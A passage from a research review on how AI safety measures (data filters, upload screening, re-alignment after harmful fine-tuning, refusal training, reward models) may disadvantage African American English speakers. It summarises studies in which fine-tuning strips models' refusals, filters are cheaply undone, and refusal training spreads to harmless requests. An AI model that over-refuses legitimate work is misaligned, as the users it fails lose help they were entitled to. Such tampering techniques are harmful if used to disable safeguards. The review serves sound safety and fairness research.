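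The 4chan experiment undermines the assumption that removing toxic text makes later safety training work better. But it measured how easily developers could detoxify a model, not whether the detoxification would survive fine-tuning. It also used Perspective API to score toxicity, so a model that merely avoided AAE or words like "gay" would have scored as less toxic. The experiment doesn't show that restoring AAE to a corpus would make a model safer either, since AAE and 4chan posts have little in common except that they tend to set off the same classifiers.

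### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues explain why their filter worked when these others had not by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. They think a filter can durably remove knowledge but not propensities. By knowledge they mean precise facts that a model can learn from only a small share of its training documents. A propensity is a way of behaving, such as insulting people or going along with any request. A model that can write English and was trained on text about quarrels can put together an insult, so a few examples are enough to make it start insulting people.

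To test this, they took two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 pairs of harmful requests and answers. Across several variants, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of an assistant complying. The explanation fits these results but remains a hypothesis, because the models were small and the experiment differs from the biology experiment in several ways, including model size and the type of test.

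A later experiment shows that filtering can change a model's propensities, not just its knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of artificial intelligence from the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-weight model. They then asked it to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI system in thousands of scenarios. It chose the bad action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Adding stories about well-behaved AI systems, without removing anything, lowered the rate to 9%. Here too, adding good examples helped far more than filtering. These percentages also come from models that nobody had tried to corrupt, which is an easier test than tamper resistance.

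If the distinction holds even roughly, the filters known to remove AAE and text about gay people are the hardest to justify as a defense against tampering, and tamper resistance conflicts much less with fairness to dialects than feared. A developer may still want a toxicity filter for other reasons. For example, Welbl and colleagues found that theirs made a model less abusive toward speakers of both dialects. But a developer who drops the filter to spare dialect speakers would probably lose little or no tamper resistance.

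The distinction doesn't help with over-broad subject filters. If a developer filtered out everything about drugs or sex work, for example, the filter would be removing knowledge, and its effect might well last. But it would also remove safety advice for drug users and sex workers.

### Removing words instead of documents

A more precise filter would reduce these losses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. One version replaced each medical token with a blank. Another kept the medical tokens in the input but never trained the model to predict them.

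For the same loss of medical knowledge, both token-filtering methods preserved more of the models' knowledge of biology than removing whole documents did. With token replacement, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, it was as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Token filtering was also harder to undo. Reversing it took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as reversing a leading method for erasing knowledge after training, while reversing document filtering took 1.5 times as much.

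Precision could matter a lot for dialects. The C4 blocklist deletes a whole family story because of one listed word, while a token filter would delete only the word. Even token filtering might not be precise enough for AAE, where some of the words that classifiers flag are part of the grammar. In "I saw his ass yesterday", a token filter for profanity would remove the construction that a model needs to learn. Letting the model read the word without training it to predict the word might be a reasonable compromise, because the model could learn to understand the phrase while rarely writing it. Rathi and Radford filtered only medical text, so all of this is speculation.

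Their experiment does show how a model might answer patients if its filter had removed ordinary health information. They gave the models common questions that people type into search engines and had another AI system judge the answers. The models with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Some answers were obviously broken, such as one that called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating "bacteria". Others were false but mostly coherent, such as one that said dry lips could be a symptom of cancer, and a patient might believe answers like that. The experiment was designed to produce this effect, so the results aren't a criticism of the method. But if a biology filter removed most pages about HIV treatment, the people who needed that information might get similar answers.

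The researchers also trained the models to refuse health questions but answer everything else. The model with blanked-out tokens refused twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model and hardly any other questions. Document filtering, a cruder method, led the model to refuse ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, even though it had been trained to answer them.

Rathi and Radford think that filtered models learn to refuse by telling familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. If so, a model that saw hardly any text in a dialect such as AAE during pretraining might also treat a harmless question in that dialect as unfamiliar and refuse it. The experiment had no dialect prompts, so it doesn't show whether this would happen, but this would be easy to test.

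In these experiments, aggressive filters that removed a lot of harmless text did less lasting damage as models grew, because a larger model learns more from each remaining example. That works for a big subject like biology, where plenty of text survives, but a larger model won't necessarily solve the problem for a dialect that made up one document in a thousand before filtering.

### What protein models add

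Maiwald and colleagues measured collateral loss most cleanly, although their study involves no human language. Protein language models learn to predict the amino acids in a protein much as chatbots learn to predict words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and measured how well the models handled viral and other proteins.

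The filter did almost no harm on non-viral proteins, where the prediction loss changed by at most 0.008. In the model with 650 million weights, the loss on viral proteins rose by roughly 0.4. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins removed this protection, restoring the lost performance for about $80 at most, even in the largest model.

Web filters are unlikely to be as accurate. The protein filter used biologists' records of which organism each protein comes from, so it rarely mislabeled a harmless protein as viral. A web filter has to estimate what a page is about, and the biology blocklist seems to have been wrong most of the time. The protein results suggest that removing a subject needn't hurt the rest of a model's knowledge when the labels are right. The harm to particular groups would then depend mainly on whose pages the filter mislabels.

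### Screening the data that users upload

Companies that keep their models' weights private face a different kind of tampering, in which customers upload harmful examples for fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues list light content filters among the defenses for this stage, along with mixing safety examples into the customer's data and limiting how far training can move the weights. The provider typically screens the customer's file with a classifier. The provider can then reject the file if too many examples are flagged, as the paper on cipher attacks describes, or drop the flagged examples and train on the rest, as *DataShield* does with its own scores.

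Raising the limit on flagged examples to spare dialect speakers would let some harmful files through. Hossain and colleagues test defenses on files in which 5% or 30% of the examples are harmful. To catch a 5% file by counting flags, a provider can't set the limit much above 5%. Yet one of Sap and colleagues' classifiers flagged 26.0% of harmless AAE tweets and 4.5% of harmless white-aligned tweets. Used as an upload filter, it would raise as many flags on a harmless file of AAE messages as on a white-aligned file in which about 22% of the examples were harmful, so no limit could accept the first file and reject the second.

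Dropping individual examples would avoid rejecting the whole upload but might defeat its purpose. Suppose the youth organization from the first section submitted 1,000 harmless messages so that its chatbot could understand its members. At those error rates, the filter would discard about 260 of them if they were in AAE and about 45 if they were in Mainstream English. It would tend to discard the messages with the most distinctive vocabulary, which would be the most useful for training the chatbot. The organization might never find out why the result was disappointing.

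These figures come from an old classifier and tweets, and a provider's current system may do much better. The seven training datasets in *SafeTuneBed* cover tasks such as news, mathematics and database queries, and none consists of dialect writing. A defense could therefore do well on this benchmark and still reject a community's file.

The loss would be especially unfortunate because fine-tuning is one of the few ways a community can fix a model that handles its language badly. If a pretraining filter removed much of a dialect and an upload filter then blocked the examples meant to teach it, the second filter would make the harm from the first harder to fix. People can avoid the upload filter by fine-tuning an open model on their own computers, but a small organization may not have the equipment or expertise.

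Screening for offensive content also misses much of the danger. Guo and colleagues broke a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples, and an abuse classifier would have flagged none of them. A provider could instead test the finished model on harmful requests before releasing it. That would catch accidental damage as well as deliberate tampering, without requiring the provider to judge how the customer's members talk to each other.

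## Re-alignment experiments: restoring safety after fine-tuning

A provider that finds its fine-tuned model now complies with harmful requests can discard the model or repair it. Researchers have published many repair methods, and most do well on the usual tests. Those tests almost never compare groups of users, so the argument that repair is worse for some groups than others is based mainly on how the methods work.

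### Retraining on safety examples

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model once more, this time on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues measured how many pairs this takes for two chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Ten pairs brought the success rate of harmful requests back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had raised it. Fifty pairs were enough after 5,000 harmless examples.

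So few examples can hardly teach a model what harm is. Like Cao and colleagues, Guo and colleagues conclude that the damaged model still recognizes harmful requests, and they trace the damage to the last layers, which turn this recognition into a refusal. To check, they ran the safe and damaged models on the same requests and copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model to the damaged one just as the answer began. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing over complying. They also made damaged models begin every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without any retraining.

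The forced apology is weaker evidence than the copied state, because an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" will probably end in a refusal whatever the question was, and the paper reports the effect only for harmful requests. Retraining may also cause indiscriminate refusal, since a model that had learned to refuse everything would also score 0%. The paper's three tests of general ability wouldn't reliably detect this because they are multiple-choice. Software usually scores such tests by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, so a model can do well even if it would refuse the same questions in conversation.

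Those tests did reveal one side effect. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, one of the eight repaired models fell from 66.5% to 55.8% and another from 78.6% to 65.5%. None of the other six lost a full point. The first model's loss was 10.6 points on BoolQ but only 3.6 when averaged over all three tests. An average could hide a loss limited to AAE in the same way.

Retraining can also make a model less safe. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tampered with four chat models using up to 390 harmful questions and answers, then tried to repair two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with six training methods. Gemma 2 had resisted five of the six kinds of tampering. When the researchers re-aligned it anyway, three of the repair methods made it less safe. Llama 3.1 also became less safe in a few cases. A provider that re-aligned every outside model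 as a precaution could therefore reduce the safety of some that had nothing wrong with them.

The most effective repair was usually direct preference optimization, which shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same request and makes the good one more likely. It also reduced Llama 3.1's general ability.

The kinds of harm that remained after repair also depended mostly on the dataset of safety examples, whatever the model or training method. The dataset that covered more kinds of harm worked better. If a dataset contained little abuse aimed at a particular group, the repaired model might protect that group less. The researchers didn't test this, because they sorted their results by type of harm and not by target.

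### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, repair a model by doing arithmetic on its weights. Their method, RESTA, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original safe model on about 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, so that it loses its refusals.
2. Subtract the unsafe copy's weights from the safe model's. The difference is the safety vector.
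3. Add a fraction γ of this vector to the model that needs repair.

θ(repaired) = θ(tampered) + γ × [θ(safe) − θ(unsafe)]

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, and γ was 0.5 in the main experiments. Chat training teaches helpfulness as well as refusal, so skipping the first step and subtracting the original pretrained model from the chat model would give a difference that mixes the two.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA after full fine-tuning and after LoRA, which uses less compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Across three collections of harmful questions, RESTA cut the share of unsafe answers from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning and from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA, while the models kept most of their new skills.

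RESTA also made models safer in Chinese and Vietnamese, even though its vector was built from English questions. This is encouraging for dialects, since AAE is far closer to Mainstream English than Vietnamese is. However, the tests in both languages were translated from the collection that supplied the vector's 100 questions, so they were not fully independent. They also measured only whether a model refused harmful requests, not whether it accepted harmless ones.

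### Projecting and pruning

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, remove part of what fine-tuning changed and need no training examples to do it. For each layer, they subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's and use the difference, V, as a guide to the directions that matter for safety:

V = W(chat) − W(pretrained)

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

In these formulas, W is the layer's table of weights, Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ is V's overall size. Safe LoRA compares ΔW, the change fine-tuning made to the layer, with CΔW, and replaces ΔW with CΔW if their similarity is below a threshold τ. Multiplying by C favors the parts of the update along directions in which chat training changed the layer a lot, and shrinks the rest.

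After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on 100 purely harmful examples, Safe LoRA brought its average harmfulness rating to 1.055 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. A good balance between safety and usefulness required changing about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 and up to 35% in Llama 3.

Safe LoRA did much worse in a later comparison. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 on data with between 0% and 20% harmful examples. The average harmful score was 37.3% without a defense and 30.5% with Safe LoRA. Some of the discrepancy may come from the threshold, since a higher threshold reverts more of the fine-tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. Safe LoRA's strength is therefore adjustable, like that of the detoxification methods, and testing it at one strength reveals little about its side effects at another.

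*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) prunes the model after fine-tuning, deleting the weights most responsible for harmful output in a single step. Huang and colleagues report a lower harmful score with no loss of accuracy on the fine-tuned task. The effect on a dialect would depend on what else those weights do. If the weights that produce insults also produce reclaimed or in-group uses of the same words, pruning would weaken both.

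### Learning from a safe teacher

Distillation trains one model to copy another's predictions. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, use two teachers: the original safe model and the tampered model itself. Their method, ROPD, mixes harmful requests with examples of the job that fine-tuning taught, such as writing database queries in SQL. On harmful requests, the model under repair copies the safe model. On the job examples, it copies the tampered model, so that it keeps the skill. In both cases, training reduces this quantity:

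Σᵥ q(v) × log [ q(v) / p(v) ]

Here q(v) is the probability the teacher gives token v, and p(v) is the probability the model under repair gives it. The sum covers the teacher's most likely tokens and treats all the others as one token. The sum is zero when the two models agree.

In one test on Llama-2, tampering had raised the success rate of harmful requests to 62.1%. ROPD lowered it to 2.4%, while the model's accuracy on SQL queries rose from 61.1% to 62.6%. Under the same conditions, RESTA lowered the success rate of harmful requests to 6.3%, and SQL accuracy fell to 60.0%.

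The results changed when the repair used a different prompt template, the fixed text and markers that surround a user's message. With RESTA, harmful requests then succeeded 53.1% of the time, and SQL accuracy fell to 3.6%. The test itself may explain some of this drop, because the model also had to write SQL in a different format from the one it had learned. But ROPD kept 56.6% accuracy under the same conditions, so the format can't explain all of it.

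The repaired models were also less safe when a user switched the template afterwards. Under a bare template, the Llama-2 model repaired with ROPD complied with 19.7% of harmful requests, compared with 18.6% for the original Llama-2 before any tampering. Guo, Ma and colleagues present this as a weakness that all the repairs share, but ROPD had restored the original behavior almost exactly, including its flaws. Any bias against AAE in the original model would probably return too, but it would not count as a disparate cost of the repair because it existed before.

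Some methods train toward a target beyond the original chat model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds a teacher that exaggerates the effect of chat training. For each token, the teacher takes the pretrained model's score and adds 1.2 times the change that chat training made. The method also makes tokens less likely if the pretrained model favors them more than the chat model does. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions had raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 25.5%. This method reduced the rate to 1.0%, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA.

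The tokens that the pretrained model favored were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful ones. Chat training had evidently changed the model's style as well as its tendency to help with crimes, and a teacher that exaggerates the effects of chat training exaggerates both changes. If chat training had halved the odds of a form such as "He nice", this teacher would reduce them to about 44% of their original value instead of 50%. The extra loss is small, but a stronger setting would increase it.

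Tan and colleagues repair a model while compressing it. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and they have some freedom in how to round them. *Q-realign* first trains a simple detector for harmful requests on the safe model's internal states. It then chooses the rounding so that the model's internal states stay the same for harmless inputs and move further to the harmful side of the detector for harmful ones. The average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. The method explicitly protects how the model handles the harmless examples, so if those contained no AAE, nothing in the procedure would directly protect the dialect.

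### What the papers measure

All of these methods give up some usefulness to gain safety, so their developers measure both. The table lists the main measures in eight papers on repair and in *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain and colleagues' benchmark for comparing defenses. The last column gives the closest thing from each to a comparison between groups of people.

| Work | Safety | Usefulness | Closest to a group comparison |
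|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Chen and colleagues (retraining) | Harmful requests that succeed | Knowledge, reading and science questions | None |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues (retraining) | Unsafe answers to 1,900 harmful questions | Knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense | Results by type of harm |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues (safety vector) | Unsafe answers to harmful questions | The fine-tuned task | Results in three languages |
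| Hsu and colleagues (projection) | Harmfulness rating; answers without a refusal phrase | Summaries and general chat | Results by type of harm |
| Huang and colleagues (pruning) | Harmful score | The fine-tuned task | None |
| Guo, Ma and colleagues (two teachers) | Harmful requests that succeed | SQL, summaries and shell commands | None |
| Bach and colleagues (exaggerated teacher) | Harmful answers, with and without a forced opening | Science, mathematics and truthfulness | One overall score on ToxiGen |
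| Tan and colleagues (compression) | Harmful score | The fine-tuned task | None |
| Hossain and colleagues (benchmark) | Harmfulness rating; answers without a refusal phrase | Knowledge questions and general chat | None |

None of the nine reports results by dialect, identity term or social group among its main measures. None reports how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests either. Zhang, Li and colleagues used XSTest as one of their sources. It includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, but they used only unsafe questions.

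This count doesn't prove that nobody has run such a test, since Hossain and colleagues counted 24 defenses published in a single year. More than 60% of those were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense used, which makes even their ordinary results hard to compare. But a developer who chose a repair method from the headline measures of these nine works would learn nothing about any harm to AAE speakers.

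The usual measures would also miss a fairly large harm to dialect speakers. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, and only measures of usefulness could reveal the problem. Tests that require written answers would reveal a model that refused everyone, but not one that refused mainly speakers of a dialect, unless some of the questions were in that dialect.

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, studied ways to harden a model before anyone fine-tunes it and found that the best defense can depend on how safety is measured. The version that refused most often, at 50%, was not the one whose answers OpenAI's moderation tool rated safest. Each setting had a single run with ten prompts, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, a developer who chooses a defense by its refusal rate may be choosing a model that is more likely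 to refuse in general.

The ToxiGen scores in the study by Bach and colleagues come closest to evidence about groups. But the paper treats ToxiGen as a test of usefulness and reports only one average score across all 13 demographic groups, so it can't show which groups gained or lost. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from 53.3 to 44.9 after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA raised it to 48.7, and the researchers' own method raised it to 53.5. On Llama-2, however, the score with Safe LoRA was 43.8, slightly below the unrepaired model's 44.7.

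Bach and colleagues also tried a method that needs no retraining. While the chat model was writing, they suppressed the tokens that the pretrained model favored. This cut the success rate of attacks that force the model to begin its answer with harmful text from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on eight of the nine usefulness tests changed by 1.2 points or less, but ToxiGen fell from 53.3 to 48.6. One drop on one test is weak evidence, but ToxiGen was also the only test about demographic groups, and the paper doesn't investigate why its score fell.

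### Two hypotheses about dialect

Without direct tests, the methods themselves suggest two ways in which a repair could cost dialect speakers more than others. Both are hypotheses.

A model trained on a small set of safety examples could learn to refuse whatever those examples have in common. The larger safety dataset used by Guo, Chen and colleagues paired highly toxic and harmful prompts with explicit refusals. If many such prompts contain swearing, a few dozen of them might teach the model to refuse requests that contain swearing, including a harmless AAE message about "his ass". Experiments on refusal training address more directly which features models pick up.

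The wording of the safety examples may hardly matter, though, if the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and the examples only teach it to refuse the harmful ones again. But most of the evidence that models keep this ability comes from cases where fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened their safety training. Tan and colleagues mixed 5% harmful examples into the training data and found that the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests moved closer together. Repairing a deliberately tampered model may therefore require teaching it to distinguish the two again, which would give the wording of the safety examples more influence.

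The other hypothesis is that restoring safety might undo part of what a model learned about a dialect through fine-tuning. Suppose the youth organization from the earlier example trained a chatbot on its members' AAE messages, and the training also weakened the chatbot's refusals. If a provider then added a safety vector or projected the fine-tuning update, the chatbot might lose some of what it had learned about AAE.

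For a safety vector, the loss depends on direction. Let d be the change in weights that taught the dialect, s the vector that the provider adds, and θ the angle between them. The share of the dialect update that remains is:

1 + (|s| / |d|) × cos θ

If s and d have the same length, all of the dialect update remains when they are at right angles, and half remains when they are at 120 degrees. So a safety vector removes part of the dialect update only if learning AAE moved the weights partly in the opposite direction to safety training, which could happen if safety training had taught the model to avoid AAE.

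Projection does almost the opposite. Safe LoRA shrinks the parts of an update that chat training did not emphasize, so it could remove a dialect update that had nothing to do with safety. The damage might be limited, because Safe LoRA changes only some of the layers and the models it was applied to could still summarize conversations. But summarizing in Mainstream English is closer to what a chat model already does than handling a new dialect is, so a dialect update may lose more.

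*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) gives some reason for optimism about retraining and safety vectors. It found that when developers teach refusals with LoRA, the change is largely orthogonal to the model's existing workings and harms general performance less than fine-tuning on code or finance does. If dialect knowledge is part of those existing workings, refusal training may leave it mostly alone. But the study compared the safety update with the original model, not with a later update that taught a dialect. A repair can destroy a skill learned through fine-tuning, as happened when SQL accuracy collapsed under RESTA, but it doesn't have to, since RESTA gave a good result with a matching template.

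### A parallel from unlearning

A related technique, unlearning, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain documents, for example when someone asks a company to delete their personal data. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether unlearning works as well for unusual data as for common data.

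One of their datasets consisted of emails from the energy company Enron. The Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times in it, while the Pennsylvania area code 484 appears once. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on a sample of the emails, then had it unlearn either a random selection or emails with the rarest area codes. Next, they simulated an attacker who tries to tell the unlearned emails from emails that were never in the training data. Their measure of leakage compares the attacker's success with the success against a model retrained without those emails:

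Leakage = (AUC after unlearning − AUC after retraining) / AUC after retraining

AUC is the chance that the attacker ranks a random training email above a random unseen one. Leakage is zero if unlearning works perfectly. The table shows results for one type of attack, with the gap calculated from the other two columns.

| Unlearning method | Random emails | Rare area codes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
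| None | 0.190 | 0.340 | 0.150 |
| Gradient ascent (reverses the training on those emails) | 0.089 | 0.127 | 0.038 |
| SCRUB (moves away from the old model on those emails only) | 0.167 | 0.321 | 0.154 |
| Langevin (trains on the other emails with added noise) | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.064 |

Leakage was higher for the rare area codes with every method. It also rose when the researchers changed only the area codes in the random emails to the rarest one, so the rest of the text wasn't the cause. Across most combinations of methods, attacks, datasets and models, leakage was at least 20% higher for rare data. A company that checked only random emails would underestimate the risk to people with unusual data.

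However, the first row shows a gap before any unlearning. Gradient ascent and Langevin narrowed it, and SCRUB left it about the same. By the definition of disparate cost, these methods imposed almost no extra loss on the rare emails in this example. Most of the disparity came from the original training, because models memorize unusual examples more strongly.

The study is only a parallel to re-alignment. Wei and colleagues use "minority" for any underrepresented part of a dataset, such as people with a rare area code, who are not a marginalized group. Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular documents, and re-alignment to restore a behavior. The study also measured harm as a loss of privacy rather than as refusals or poor answers.

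The problem with random samples probably does carry over. AAE is so rare in C4 that 1,000 test prompts drawn at random from the same mix of dialects would probably include none. A re-alignment test therefore has to include AAE prompts deliberately to detect any disadvantage to the people who write them.

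## Experiments on refusal training and preference models

None of the re-alignment studies compared AAE with Mainstream English, but other researchers have tested the components that re-alignment uses. The main component is a set of harmful requests paired with refusals, and another is a model that scores answers by people's preferences.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. If someone asks for help making a fake testimonial video, only the deception is harmful, but a model trained to refuse the whole request could learn to associate "create a video" with refusal. To test this, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests in a training set to keep only the harmless parts. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet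 "legally and securely". They then trained a version of Llama 3 to refuse the original requests and tested it on the rewritten ones.

The training minimized a weighted sum:

Loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests)

| Harmless requests refused | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 (refusals only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rewrites | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
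| Loosest rewrites | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The loosest rewrites kept only the general idea, such as obtaining documents from an office safely. The model still refused almost half of these rewrites when the harmless examples had four times the weight of the harmful ones.

The refusal training in this experiment re-aligned a tampered model. The starting model was an "uncensored" Llama 3, modified so that it rarely refuses anything, and it complied with at least 80% of the requests in three tests of harmful behavior. After refusal training with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca mixed in, it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. But it also refused 57% of ordinary chatbot requests and 96% of school mathematics problems, up from 5% and 0%.

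Those rates are probably much higher than a careful developer would get. The same model refused 99% of database questions, while the two-teacher repair by Guo, Ma and colleagues preserved a model's database skills. But the results show that a repair can look excellent when tested on harmful requests and still make a model nearly useless.

Refusals can start to spread to ordinary prompts early in training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. For each test prompt, they added up the probabilities that the model gave to a list of typical refusals. In the smallest model, this total reached about 10% for "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" during the early and middle stages of training. The model would still usually describe the hurricane, but a small change to the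 prompt could make it refuse. The average total for 300 ordinary prompts also rose sharply.

Lu and colleagues explain the spread by how similar the model finds two prompts. Training it to refuse a toxic prompt x changes the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ roughly in proportion to that similarity:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how much updating the weights on x also changes the model's predictions for x′. K was high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that sounded toxic, such as a question about killing a computer process, and it stayed about the same throughout training. The model learned to refuse without getting better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

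The same measure, K, could test the first hypothesis about dialect, that re-alignment teaches a model to refuse whatever its safety examples have in common. If K between toxic prompts and harmless messages were higher for messages in AAE than for those in Mainstream English, refusal training should increase refusals of the harmless AAE messages more. Lu and colleagues did not make that comparison.

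### Attaching refusals to a word

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether a model can learn to refuse because of a single word. They started with 256 harmful requests, each with an answer that explained the danger but did not explicitly refuse. Then they chose a word, such as "shoot", and added a refusal like "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained it. The table shows how often the trained model helped with harmless questions that contained the same word, such as where to shoot a good photo.

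| Word | Without refusal statements | With statements attached to that word |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% |

Each percentage comes from 50 questions, so the drop for "kill" amounts to only three questions. The result for "money" is also less clear, because help with those questions fell to 42% even when the statements were attached to one of the other four words. But for each of the five words, the model helped least when the refusals were attached to that word.

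If about 50 examples can do this to "shoot", a similar number might do it to "gay" or a reclaimed slur. Kim and Kim didn't test identity terms, but a released model provides some evidence. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), Gemma-3-12B failed to complete harmless sentences 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than White. An instruction in AAE caused no such increase. Nearly all of these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The experiment used a single instruction to represent AAE, so it provides little evidence about requests written entirely in the dialect.

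### Making refusals more precise

Changing the structure of the training answers can prevent many of these mistakes. When Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers that opened with a refusal and then gave a reason, the model helped with only 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest. For example, it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Removing the refusal and keeping the reason raised the figure to 71%, and reasons that named the requested action raised it to 80%. The model's compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2% and 6%.

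Mistaken refusals come partly from repeating any fixed opening. When Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", the model helped with only 44% of the XSTest questions. The explicit refusals and forced apologies that Guo, Chen and colleagues used for repair could therefore lead to more mistaken refusals.

Xue and colleagues instead replaced the 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca with 248 based on their rewritten requests. The repaired Llama 3 then refused 21% of ordinary chatbot requests rather than 57%, and 1% of mathematics problems rather than 96%. It also complied with harmful requests more often, at 8.0% compared with 1.4% on one test. With looser rewrites, the model still refused 55% to 60% of ordinary requests.

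Harmless examples seem to help mainly when they closely resemble the harmful ones, so adding thousands of harmless requests in Mainstream English might do little for AAE speakers. A few hundred harmless AAE messages that share words and constructions with the harmful examples could be more useful, although Xue and colleagues tested similarity of content, not dialect.

Lu and colleagues added a contrastive learning stage before refusal training. This stage pushed the model's internal representations of 500 toxic prompts away from those of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sounded toxic. They then trained the model to refuse in the usual way.

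| Model | Measure | Refusal training alone | Harmless prompts added to the data | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless prompts answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless prompts answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

The harmless test prompts in the table come from OR-Bench, which is a fairer test than XSTest because Lu and colleagues used XSTest in training. The contrastive stage slightly reduced general knowledge. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%.

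None of the three studies breaks down its main results by dialect or identity term. Their remedies could reduce a disparity, but they could also widen one if they made a model much better at recognizing harmless Mainstream English and no better with AAE. For example, a contrastive stage that teaches a model about computer processes won't necessarily teach it what "his ass" means in AAE.

### Reward models and AAE

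A preference model, usually called a reward model, gives a score to an answer. To train one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and mark which is better. They then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which several re-alignment studies use, skips the separate reward model, but the trained chatbot still contains an implicit score:

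Score of answer y to request x = log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives the answer after preference training, and π₀ is the same probability before it. An answer scores well if the training made it more likely.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models of both kinds on AAE. It used 1,843 requests from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each request with a better and a worse answer. A program translated the requests and answers into AAE by applying grammar and sound rules, such as dropping "is". A reward model is correct when it scores the better answer higher.

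All 17 models did worse in AAE. Their average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The most accurate model, at 89%, also lost four points, so a good overall score doesn't rule out a drop in AAE.

The mistakes could harm AAE speakers in opposite ways. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred an answer that gave out a number when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another reward model compared answers to someone asking where to have a sick dog put down. It preferred a sympathetic answer that suggested seeing a vet when the text was in Mainstream English, but a flat refusal when it was in AAE. Mire and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each type of mistake is.

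Some of the lost accuracy could be due to the translations, since a reward model may have trouble with unnatural text in any dialect. AAE speakers had found that each of the main grammar rules gave acceptable results at least 91% of the time. But in an earlier test of the sound rules, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the naturalness of translated posts at only 3.0 out of 5.

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models score text lower just because it is in AAE. On the translated answers, all 17 models scored Mainstream English higher. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, nine models scored AAE significantly higher, six scored Mainstream English higher, and two showed no clear difference. Most of these texts were tweets that didn't respond to a request, which is unusual input for a reward model. Still, the difference between the two results makes it hard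 to conclude that reward models penalize AAE in general.

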